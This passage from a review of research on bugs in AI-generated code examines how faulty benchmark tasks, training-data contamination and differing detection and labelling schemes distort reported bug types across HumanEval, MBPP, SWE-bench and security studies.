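Dou and colleagues have a separate label for incomplete or ambiguous task descriptions. They used it for none of the answers to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks and for 0.8% of the answers to APPS+ tasks. That share is the same for all seven models, which suggests that the label applies to about five of the 600 tasks and that every model failed those tasks.

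Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *MHPP*, found many more such cases in the original MBPP. They analysed the errors of strong models such as GPT-4 and attributed 18.82% to the tasks: 10.59% to unclear descriptions and 8.23% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. These percentages are consistent with 16 of 85 errors. MBPP+ contains only tasks that people had checked, which probably explains part of the difference. The two teams may also have differed on how unclear a prompt must be before a failure is attributed to the task instead of the model.

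*When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) deliberately made HumanEval and MBPP task descriptions ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, but judged the answers with the original tests. A model could therefore fail even if it followed the altered description sensibly.

### Errors in HumanEval and MBPP

Koohestani and colleagues found incorrect tests, incorrect reference solutions and imprecise descriptions in HumanEval, as well as weak tests. De Bekker's master's thesis *AI for Software Engineering* (2024), where part of this work began, illustrates these faults with three tasks.

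The prompt for task 47 asks for the median of a list and gives 15 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20. The correct median is 8, the average of the two middle values when the list is sorted, 6 and 10. The faulty example would cause a bug if a model changed a correct method to reproduce it, and the code would then fail any test that expects the correct median.

HumanEval's task 95, where GPT-3.5 called `islower()` on a number in Gao and colleagues' survey, requires a function that returns True if a dictionary's keys are all lower-case or all upper-case strings. The reference solution stops checking as soon as the second key matches the first, so it wrongly returns True for the keys "abcd", "abce" and "abcF". HumanEval's own tests don't catch this error, but if a researcher adds this input and takes the expected output from the reference solution, correct code will fail. Koohestani and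 colleagues report that several extended versions of HumanEval inherited errors in this way, although HumanEval+ corrected this solution.

Task 163 asks for "the even digits between a and b", and the reference solution returns the even one-digit numbers from a to b inclusive. The prompt's examples show that 2 and 8 should give 2, 4, 6 and 8, while 10 and 14 should give an empty list. These examples rule out two other readings that De Bekker raises. One is that "between" could exclude both ends, and the other is that the numbers between 10 and 14 include 12, which contains the even digit 2. A model's answer of 10, 12 and 14 therefore contradicts an example in the prompt, whereas the example in the tuple task did not resolve the ambiguity.

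Some MBPP tasks have incorrect tests. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a task called `empty_dit`, in which a function must check whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty. One test expects True for a list whose first item is `{1, 2}`, so every correct answer fails.

Estimates of how common such errors are depend on which part of a task researchers check. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) examined the prompts of nine benchmarks and found incorrect examples in 1.5% of HumanEval's prompts. Liu, Xia and colleagues' figure of more than 10% is for HumanEval's reference solutions, and many of those mistakes would not make correct code fail the original tests, as task 95 shows.

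### HumanEvalNext: corrections and added difficulty

Koohestani and colleagues revised all 164 HumanEval tasks by hand to create HumanEvalNext, which de Bekker's thesis calls HumanEvalPro. The first draft took more than 100 hours, and a second person then spent 16 hours reviewing the changes. The paper calls this review independent, but the thesis identifies the reviewer as Koohestani, the paper's first author.

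The revision combined corrections with changes meant to make the benchmark harder. The second column shows how each change should affect scores.

| Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Corrected tests and reference solutions | Higher where correct code had failed, lower where wrong code had passed |
| Clearer descriptions, and types for all inputs and outputs | Higher |
| More checks in the tests (2,551 instead of 1,325), including edge cases | Lower |
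| Fewer examples in some prompts | Lower |
| Harder versions of some tasks | Lower |

Koohestani and colleagues compared the scores of ten open models on HumanEval, HumanEval+ and HumanEvalNext. Average pass@1 was 70.0% on HumanEval and 38.8% on HumanEvalNext, a fall of 31.2 percentage points. The median fall was 26.0 points. CodeQwen1.5 dropped from 87.2% to 11.0%, which made the average fall considerably larger.

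This 31.2-point fall does not measure how many HumanEval tasks were faulty. If the main problem had been correct code failing, repairing the tasks would have raised the scores. The same models scored 11.3 points lower on HumanEval+, which mainly adds tests, than on HumanEval, so stronger tests could explain roughly a third of the fall. The remaining 19.9 points reflect some mixture of corrections, harder tasks, different edge cases and fewer examples. Nobody has published scores for a version with only the corrections, so their effect is unknown.

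Some of the fall may come from differences in how the models were tested rather than from the benchmark. De Bekker chose models with published scores, and two of the HumanEval scores, 30.72% and 80.22%, do not correspond to a whole number of the 164 tasks, while all the HumanEvalNext scores do. The HumanEval scores therefore probably include some that other people measured with different prompts or settings.

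Small revisions to tasks can change a model's score. The review of the first draft led to a redesign of two tasks, extra tests for 15 and minor wording changes in 25. Nine of the ten models' scores changed by at most 2 points, but the other fell by 5 points, or about eight tasks. The two redesigned tasks could account for at most 1.2 points of that drop.

Koohestani and colleagues also had an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini revise the tasks. Two reviewers slightly preferred its version to the human one, and models scored on average 48.4 points lower on it than on HumanEval. The lower scores don't show that the benchmark is better, since new faults also lower scores, and the researchers noticed that some of the agent's reference solutions made unintended assumptions.

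They then refined the process and applied it to 100 MBPP tasks, on which scores fell by 13.4 points. When a new reference solution failed some of the new tests, the process could drop those tests, provided that the remaining ones still outnumbered the tests in the original suite. The dropped tests could be exactly the ones that would have exposed a wrong reference solution.

### Audits of SWE-bench

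Repository tasks are especially likely to have correct code marked wrong, because developers wrote the tests for their own fixes. The engineers who reviewed tasks for SWE-bench Verified tried to remove such cases, along with tests that failed because of how the computer was set up.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that this review had missed many faults. It had audited 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be faulty.

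| Main problem | Tasks | Share of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes take type annotations into account. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without defining a function of that name fails with an ImportError before any test can run. A researcher who sorted failures by error message would group this one with errors caused by missing or invented names, although the model had no reason to define `get_annotation`.

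Another task comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three issues with one function. The task description covers only one issue, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given and failed the tests for the other two. Compared with the developers' patch, such an answer looks like a partial fix, a common label in studies of repository bugs.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, but the full share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

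Models can still pass some faulty tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. A model can sometimes guess what the tests require, and OpenAI found evidence that models also remember details from training.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the total at 249 (34.1%).

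Not all of these tasks reject correct code, so researchers cannot treat the 30% as the share of tasks that cause false failures. The engineers considered weak tests the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The choice of patches or tasks to audit also influences which errors an audit finds. *SWE-Bench+* (2025), a thesis from York University, examined one agent's patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests and classified 24.7% of them as suspicious because the tests were weak. Such an audit cannot find correct patches that failed. OpenAI's audit of Verified started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict.

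### Why faulty tasks matter more for strong models

As models improve, faulty tasks cause a larger share of their failures, because the models make fewer real mistakes while the number of faulty tasks stays the same. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks reject every correct answer, and all models fail these 30. A model with a 70% pass rate fails 300 tasks, so faulty tasks cause 10% of its failures. At a 95% pass rate, a model fails 50 tasks, and the share rises to 60%.

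False failures can also change the apparent mix of bugs. Suppose half of each model's real failures are misunderstandings of the task, and a researcher wrongly labels all 30 false failures as misunderstandings too.

| Pass rate | All failures | From faulty tasks | Real misunderstandings | Apparent share of misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 30 (10%) | 135 | 55% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 35 | 65% |
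| 95% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 | 80% |

The researcher would conclude that stronger models are more prone to misunderstanding, although the true share is 50% for all three. The effect is smaller if strong models pass some of the faulty tasks, as they do on SWE-bench Verified. But it can still be substantial. Jiang and colleagues considered the patch correct in 40 (16%) of their 243 failed attempts on that benchmark.

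Faulty tasks can also make different models look alike. If every model fails the same task, the models may share a weakness, or the task may reject correct answers. Generating more answers doesn't distinguish the two, because a faulty task can reject the new correct answers too.

Checking failures for faulty tasks takes less work when the model is strong. A model that passes 95% of HumanEval fails only about eight tasks, so a researcher can read the prompt, tests and reference solution for each before assigning a bug type.

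## Leaked tasks and near-perfect scores

Faulty tasks add false failures to a study's results. Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, also distorts the results by hiding real failures.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to look for the answers in the training data. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP's 500 test tasks. They moved a window along the code and counted the character changes needed to turn each stretch into the reference solution. They then ran a plagiarism detector on the 500 closest matches for each task. The detector ignores variable names, so it can recognise copies with renamed variables.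 They counted a task as seen if either method gave a perfect score.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in the Pile | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Tasks seen in the Stack | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| StarCoderBase's pass rate on tasks seen in the Stack | 64.5% | 71.2% |
| StarCoderBase's pass rate on the other tasks | 22.6% | 33.8% |

Short, common functions turn up in any large collection of code, so Riddell and colleagues checked whether the tasks that StarCoderBase had seen in its training data, the Stack, were simply easier. CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of the 104 MBPP tasks seen in the Stack, compared with 19.6% of all the MBPP tasks, so the 104 tasks were not easier in general. The same check does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks seen in the Pile were also in the Stack.

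A perfect score does not always mean a leak. For an MBPP task on counting positive numbers, the plagiarism detector gave a perfect score to a function that counts numbers less than or equal to zero. The search can also miss leaks, because it covered only part of the training data and looked for only one solution per task. Estimates therefore vary with the method. Dai and colleagues used a different tool, which flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test tasks. They suggest that the crowdworkers, who could consult the internet, took some questions from websites.

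### Comparing scores by date

Many developers do not disclose their training data. In those cases, researchers can compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records the release dates of 511 contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024. DeepSeek-Base-33B solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated training cutoff.

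The later problems are unlikely to have been harder, because GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same period. The size of the drop is less certain, because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest website, were fairly stable. A bug study that combined problems from the two sites could therefore mix leaked tasks with new ones.

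This method does not work for HumanEval or MBPP, whose tasks all date from 2021. Jain and colleagues instead compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems. A small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on the contest problems. Most models with such a gap were open models that developers had fine-tuned, or trained further on selected examples. Jain and colleagues suspect that these examples were too similar to HumanEval. The gap is only indirect evidence of this, since contest problems also require different skills.

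### Disguising SWE-bench tasks

Another approach is to disguise a familiar task and see whether the score falls. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They kept the bugs and tests the same but reworded the issues, renamed each project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behaviour. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`.

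| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may explain its larger drop. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2.0. Rewording prompts is therefore not enough to protect a bug study from contamination.

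Some of the drop may occur because the renamed code is harder for anyone to understand, whether or not they remember the original. The name `QuerySet` hints at what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its pass rate stayed at 17.3%. But that is only 19 solved tasks, and a drop of the same relative size as on Verified would have reduced the count by four or five, which random variation could hide.

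Other experiments tested memorization directly. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks, while no model exceeded 53% on tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench. The researchers also showed models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, because many fixes are only a line or two long.

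For its February 2026 report, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task. All three reproduced developers' fixes or exact details of the issue for some tasks, and in one case Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the report does not show how common such recall is.

### How leaks change the mix of bugs

In Riddell and colleagues' results, StarCoderBase failed 292 of the 500 MBPP tasks, including 30 of the 104 it had seen in training. If it had failed the seen tasks as often as the others, it would have failed about 69 of them. By this rough estimate, the leak seems to have removed about 39 failures.

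Leaks probably affect hard tasks more than easy ones, so they may change the mix of bugs a study finds. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the ten leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified without the contaminated tasks. All ten scores fell by more than a fifth of their original value on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours, and by less than a tenth on shorter tasks. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, because the remaining tasks may also be harder or easier than those removed. Still, if long tasks produce more incomplete fixes, a study with leaked tasks would find too few of these fixes.

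Leaks can also hide faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 referred to Django's release notes and correctly linked the parameter to version 4.1. A model without this knowledge would probably fail, and a researcher might count the missing parameter as the model's mistake.

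Agents also find the right code more easily in familiar projects. When Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects, agents took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code. In one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch after 37 steps in the original project and 217 in the disguised one. The longer attempt would have ended without a patch under the 50-step limit that Deng and colleagues used for SWE-Bench Pro. A study of familiar projects may therefore underestimate how often agents run out of steps.

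A model can fail a task even after seeing an answer in training. One MBPP task asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. StarCoderBase's training data, The Stack, contains at least ten similar solutions, but the model added up all the whole numbers below n, which gives 15 instead of 12 for n = 6.

Memorization can even cause bugs when someone changes a familiar task. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to the conditions of well-known school-level problems, and leading models' performance fell by more than 50%, apparently because they gave the answers to the original versions. The same could happen with code, though these were not programming tasks. HumanEval's task 121 asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, which is 12 for the list `[5, 8, 7, 1]`. If a researcher changed "even positions" to "odd positions", the correct result would be 1, but a model that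 repeated the original solution would produce code that still returns 12.

A researcher would probably label this bug a misunderstanding or a counting error. To test whether memory caused it, the researcher could put the same condition into an unfamiliar task. If the model handled the condition correctly there, it had probably repeated a remembered solution in the original task.

An answer can also leak through the prompt instead of the training data. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench in which, for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution appeared in the issue or its comments. Copying it is legitimate, but a model that does so has little chance to make its own mistakes.

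### When few failures remain

A benchmark is saturated when leading models pass nearly all of its tasks, which leaves a bug study with little to examine. HumanEval was saturated by 2025, when Koohestani and colleagues reported scores close to 100% for recent models. GPT-4-Turbo's 83.5% on MBPP dates from late 2023, so it is a poor guide to leading models' current scores.

Announcements of new models now commonly include results on repository benchmarks. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.7, but its main results excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). No laboratory seems to have made a similar announcement about HumanEval or MBPP.

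Newer benchmarks can also saturate quickly. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That reduces failures per model from about 561 to 144, and some of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks.

HumanEval leaves far fewer failures. A model that passes 97% of its 164 tasks fails about five, so each failure makes up 20% of the bug mix. The table shows how uncertain the shares become. The first three failure counts come from the HumanEval study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. The counts of missed edge cases are invented, each set to about 40% of the failures. The last column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which treats the failures as a random sample from a larger set of similar failures.

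| Model | Failures | Missed edge cases | Plausible range for their true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 110 | 44 | 31–49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 17 | 27–56% |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 7 | 20–61% |
| A model that passes 97% | 5 | 2 | 12–77% |

Comparisons between two strong models are even less reliable. Suppose missed edge cases make up 40% of both models' bugs in the long run, and each model fails five tasks. The observed shares would differ by at least 40 percentage points in about a third of such comparisons. Rare bugs may also not appear at all. A type that accounts for 10% of a model's bugs has a 59% chance of being absent from five failures. A researcher can still describe the five failures individually, but percentages would suggest more precision than the data support.

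### Bug mixes from older models

Older models fail often enough to give larger samples of bugs, and many of the published breakdowns of bug types come from Codex, GPT-3.5 and similar models. Of the 126 studies in the survey by Gao and colleagues, 52 appeared between July 2025 and June 2026. But fewer than 10% of the studies tested Claude models, and the newest one named in the survey is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

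Gao and colleagues find that low-level bugs, such as syntax errors, become less common as models improve. Studies that give several models the same tasks support this. In one, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, only the smaller models wrote meaningless code.

The survey's counts are a poor test of this trend because they measure how many studies reported a type of bug, not how often models produced it. Syntax bugs appear in 5 of the 11 studies of Codex (45%) and 9 of the 12 studies of DeepSeek-Coder (75%), although DeepSeek-Coder is the newer model.

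The counts also depend on how many studies have examined a model. Gao and colleagues warn that the most-studied models also show the most types of bugs. For example, bugs in test code appear in 8 of the 67 studies of general-purpose GPT models and in none of the 6 studies of Claude. Even if studies of Claude reported such bugs at the same rate, there would be almost a 50% chance that six studies would report none. The wide range of bugs recorded for GPT models is therefore weak evidence that they make more kinds of mistakes than other models.

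This warning is compatible with the decline in low-level bugs, which concerns how often a given model makes them. The evidence for the decline is stronger where researchers compared models on the same tasks, but contamination may exaggerate the decline on old benchmarks. A model that repeats a memorised solution will rarely make syntax errors, even if it still makes them in unfamiliar code.

The older studies are still useful as lists of bugs to look for, but their percentages may not apply to newer models. Suppose an old model makes 40 logic errors and 20 syntax errors, and a newer one makes 20 logic errors and no syntax errors. The share of logic errors rises from 67% to 100%, even though their number halves.

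## How detection and labelling decide the bug type

Two researchers can examine the same incorrect AI-generated code and report different types of bugs. One may run tests and count failures, while the other runs a code-checking tool and counts warnings. Even if both find the same mistake, one may label it by its error message and the other by its likely cause.

### What tests, tools and readers detect

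In the current version of the survey by Gao and colleagues, 39% of studies used dynamic analysis, which means running the code, usually against tests. Static analysis appears in 35% of studies and manual code reading in 28%. These shares total 102%, more than rounding can explain, so some studies used more than one method.

The function below, invented for illustration, contains a mistake that all three methods can pick up.

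```python
def top_scores(scores, n, default=0):
    """Return the n highest scores, highest first.
    If there are fewer than n, fill the gaps with default."""
    scores.sort(reverse=True)
    return scores[:n]
```

For the scores `[3, 9, 5]` and n = 2, it correctly returns `[9, 5]`. For `[7]` and n = 2, it should return `[7, 0]` but returns `[7]`.

| Method | What it reports | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
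| Tests that use only long lists | Nothing | None |
| Tests that include `[7]` and n = 2 | AssertionError | Wrong output |
| Static analysis with Pylint | The code never uses the argument `default` | Maintainability problem |
| Reading | The code never fills the gaps, and it reorders the caller's list | Missing step, perhaps also a side effect |

The AssertionError and the Pylint warning both occur because the code ignores the instruction about gaps. A study based on tests would record this mistake as a functional bug, while one based on Pylint would record it as a maintainability problem. Someone reading the code can connect the unused argument with the missing step, but must also decide whether reordering the caller's list is a bug, since the description doesn't forbid it.

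Pylint turns code into a tree and applies fixed rules to it, as *ReCatcher* (2025) explains. The rules don't take the task into account, so Pylint can't distinguish an unused variable that reflects a missed requirement from a harmless one. Gao and colleagues show a ChatGPT-generated function that looks for the most frequent substring within certain length limits but never uses the upper limit, `maxSize`. They class this as a maintainability bug. The function's results are still correct, because any long substring that repeats contains a shorter one that repeats at least as often.

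Static analysis can also check code that the tests never run, such as an error handler, and it can cover far more code than people can read. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three tools on 65,663 LiveCodeBench answers from 73 models. They found differences between models that pass rates did not capture, most clearly in maintainability. But Garousi and colleagues note that studies usually infer maintainability from tool warnings instead of measuring how much work later changes take.

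A tool's rules can also define the bug types. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) defines each type of Java bug as a list of SonarQube rules. "Resource management", for example, consists of four rules about problems such as files left open. A bug that breaks no rule would not appear in the results.

### The survey's six categories

Gao and colleagues sort the bugs from all 126 studies into six categories.

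| Category | What it covers | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Wrong results or features, including misused libraries and wrong types | 106 | 83% |
| Stability | Poor error handling, slow code and code that is hard to maintain | 75 | 59% |
| Syntax | Code that breaks the rules of the language | 61 | 48% |
| System | Problems with memory, files, databases, hardware, settings or permissions | 37 | Under 30% |
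| Test | Faults in test code | 12 | 9% |
| Unspecified | Bugs that a study describes too vaguely to classify | 10 | 7% |

(The shares are the survey's own. By its count of studies, the share for functional bugs would be 84%.)

These percentages are shares of studies, not of bugs. A study that finds 500 functional bugs and one syntax error counts once in the functional row and once in the syntax row. Syntax errors could therefore be rare in all 61 studies, even though 48% of the studies report them.

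The share of each bug type also depends on what researchers looked for. Test bugs can appear only if a study examines test code, and few studies ask a model to write any. Some researchers remove a bug type before labelling. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, discarded 27 answers with syntax errors because they wanted to study errors that a compiler does not catch.

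The survey's categories changed between its two versions. The first version had eight, including one for code style and one for hallucination. In the second, Gao and colleagues moved code style into stability and treated hallucination as a cause of bugs instead of a type. A call to an invented function could therefore count as a hallucination in 2025 and as a functional bug in 2026.

The researchers acknowledge that some boundaries between bug types remain blurred. In one of their examples, a Java method by ChatGPT swaps two items in a list without handling invalid positions. The caption labels this a performance bug, but under the survey's definitions, poor error handling is a reliability problem. Both types belong to stability, so relabelling the bug would change a breakdown of stability bugs but not the 59%.

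### Error names, locations and causes

GPT-3.5's answer to HumanEval's task 121 starts the loop at the second element instead of the first. This error shows how much a bug's label depends on the labelling scheme.

| What the label describes | Label for this answer |
|---|---|
| The Python exception | AssertionError |
| The location of the mistake | Loop error |
| The specific mistake | Mismatched indexing convention |
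| The broad category in the survey | Functional bug |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues published the "loop error" label. The other labels follow from the definitions of the schemes.

Exception names are the cheapest labels, but AssertionError covers almost every wrong output.

Researchers can label an error by its location, which shows a developer where to look, or by its cause, which is an attempt to explain what the model got wrong. The choice can change how similar models appear. In their study of HumanEval, Wang and colleagues found that the locations of errors were distributed similarly across six models, but the causes varied significantly, even for the same task.

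Chen, Yu and colleagues label the mistake and the reason for it separately. They tested GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder on Python and Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and identified 17 types of mistakes and six underlying reasons. To find the mistakes, they first had an automatic tool repair each wrong answer with small changes, then compared the two versions. This respects the model's own approach, but the label can depend on which repair the tool finds. In `top_scores`, for example, a repair could add the missing zeros at the end or extend the list before sorting it. (With negative scores, only the first repair would work.)

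### A crash that fits two categories

HumanEval's task 100 asks for the number of stones on each level of a pile with n levels. The first level has n stones, and each level has two more than the one before, so the answer for n = 3 is `[3, 5, 7]`. The model CodeGen wrote a function that works like this shorter version:

```python
def make_a_pile(n):
    step = 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 1
    return [n] + make_a_pile(n + step)
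```

One function calls itself repeatedly until Python raises a RecursionError. Wang and colleagues label this a memory error caused by an infinite loop. Gao and colleagues follow that label and class the error as a system bug, the same category as hardware and database problems.

But the fault is in the function's logic, not the computer's memory. The code has no rule for when to stop. It also adds 1 instead of 2 after an odd number, so it would return `[3, 4, 6]` even if it stopped after three levels. A researcher who classified the failure by its cause could reasonably call it a functional bug, while one who sorted by exception would put it under RecursionError, and the wrong addition would not appear in the results.

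### Invented content as a type or a cause

Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" is a type of bug, a cause of bugs or something separate from both. *Beyond Functional Correctness*, the study of hallucinations in HumanEval and CoderEval answers (not the paper by Huang, Mahmud and colleagues with the same main title), treats it as separate. In that study, an answer contains a hallucination only if it openly contradicts the prompt, the surrounding code or known facts. A mistake counts as an ordinary error if a reader has to work through the logic to find the conflict.

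Two wrong answers to one HumanEval task show the difference between a hallucination and a reasoning error. The task defines a number sequence in which `tri(1)` is 3. One answer sets it to 1, which contradicts the prompt, so it counts as a hallucination. The other starts with the right values but tries to read a later item in the list before calculating it, which counts as a reasoning error. Both fail the tests, the first with an AssertionError and the second with an IndexError.

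By this definition, 1,063 of the 1,962 answers with errors (54%) contained a hallucination. Another 71 answers contained a hallucination but no error. For example, a statement that has no effect can count as a hallucination without changing the result.

These numbers would be different under other definitions. *CodeHalu* (2024) identifies hallucinations by running the code, and one of its types is "logic hallucination", so the answer that reads the list too early could count as a hallucination. Gao and colleagues would call both answers functional bugs and mention hallucination only as a possible cause. They add that few of the studies they surveyed explicitly name hallucination as the cause of the bugs they report.

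It is often impossible to tell from the code what caused a bug. In another HumanEval task, CodeLlama had to combine two strings of bits with XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Its code gives 0 only when both bits are 1, so two zeros produce a 1. *Beyond Functional Correctness* classifies this as a lack of knowledge about XOR, but concedes that the model may have known the rule and written the condition incorrectly. The paper's explanation of the mistake also doesn't match the code it prints. In the scheme by Wang and colleagues, the label would probably be "incorrect condition", which applies whether or not the model knew the rule.

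The same paper attributes about 81% of hallucinations at least partly to the model. However, the people labelling the answers chose this cause whenever they saw no obvious flaw in the prompt, so the figure includes every case they could not explain otherwise. They attributed about 26% to missing specialist knowledge in the prompt. (An answer could have several causes.)

The researchers tested some of these labels by changing the supposed cause. In a sample of CoderEval tasks, they had blamed missing knowledge for hallucinations in a small DeepSeek model's answers. Seven of these answers involved a library or the project's own code. When the researchers added relevant project code to the prompts, that number fell to two. This supports the labels, although seven cases are few and any change to a prompt can change the answer.

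### How well raters agree

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of answers. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If most answers share one label and chance would produce 80% agreement, the same 90% gives a kappa of only 0.5. According to the guidelines listed in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), values above 0.6 indicate substantial agreement and values above 0.8 indicate almost perfect agreement.

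| Study | What the raters labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cause and location | Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for both |
| *Beyond Functional Correctness* | Type, cause and effect of hallucinations | Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Tambon and colleagues | Ten bug patterns | 258 of 333 answers (77%) before discussion |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues | 17 types of mistakes | No kappa; discussion until the raters agreed |

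High agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but not that the scheme identifies the right cause. Two teams could each reach 0.9 agreement with their own scheme and still give `make_a_pile` different labels. Raters also usually discuss difficult cases and rewrite the definitions before the final measurement, as Wang and colleagues did.

Agreement also tends to fall as labels become more detailed. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in code, uses a language model as a judge. The judge agreed with the human labels on the outcome for 94% of 138 responses. Among the 42 responses that both the judge and the researchers labelled as hallucinations, they agreed on the kind of behaviour in only 67%. The researchers had re-examined their own labels wherever the judge disagreed, which could only raise agreement.

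### Insecure code

A program can do everything the prompt asks and still be insecure. Suppose a function has to write a user's message to a log, and the model writes this line:

```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

A normal test would check that the message appears in the log, and the code would pass. But if the message contains a line break, the text after it starts a new line, which an attacker can make look like a genuine log entry. A security test could send such a message and check whether it creates a second entry. HumanEval, MBPP and APPS include no security tests, as *DualGauge* (2025) points out, so a study that relies on their tests would record this code as correct.

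Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) were among the first to systematically study security weaknesses in AI-generated code. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, they wrote 89 unfinished programs, mostly based on a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and had GitHub Copilot complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

The researchers designed each prompt so that a simple working answer could contain a particular weakness, which means this figure is not an estimate for everyday code. They checked each program only for that weakness and did not check whether the program worked.

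Security weaknesses raise the same labelling problems as other bugs. Pearce and colleagues show a C program that reads the number of items in a shopping list from the user and reserves memory for them without checking the number. The missing check fits four entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, from general ones such as "improper input validation" to a specific one for reserving too much memory. A table of the most common weaknesses therefore depends on how specific the researchers' labels are.

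In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the Python part of the experiment with a newer version of Copilot. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The researchers also used a newer version of the static analysis tool CodeQL and a stricter method for removing duplicates, so the improvement may not come only from Copilot. Where CodeQL could not check the code, two of the researchers read it, and they agreed on 18 of the 20 suggestions they both assessed.

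The detection method can matter more than the model version. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from SecurityEval, an older security benchmark. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's answers, while people reading the code found it in 73.84%.

### Scoring correctness and security together

A model can avoid every security weakness by writing a function that does nothing. *CWEval* (2025) therefore runs both functional and security tests on the same program. Its func@k score is the same as pass@k, while its func-sec@k score counts only programs that pass both sets of tests. For k = 1, the difference between the two scores is the share of programs that work but are insecure.

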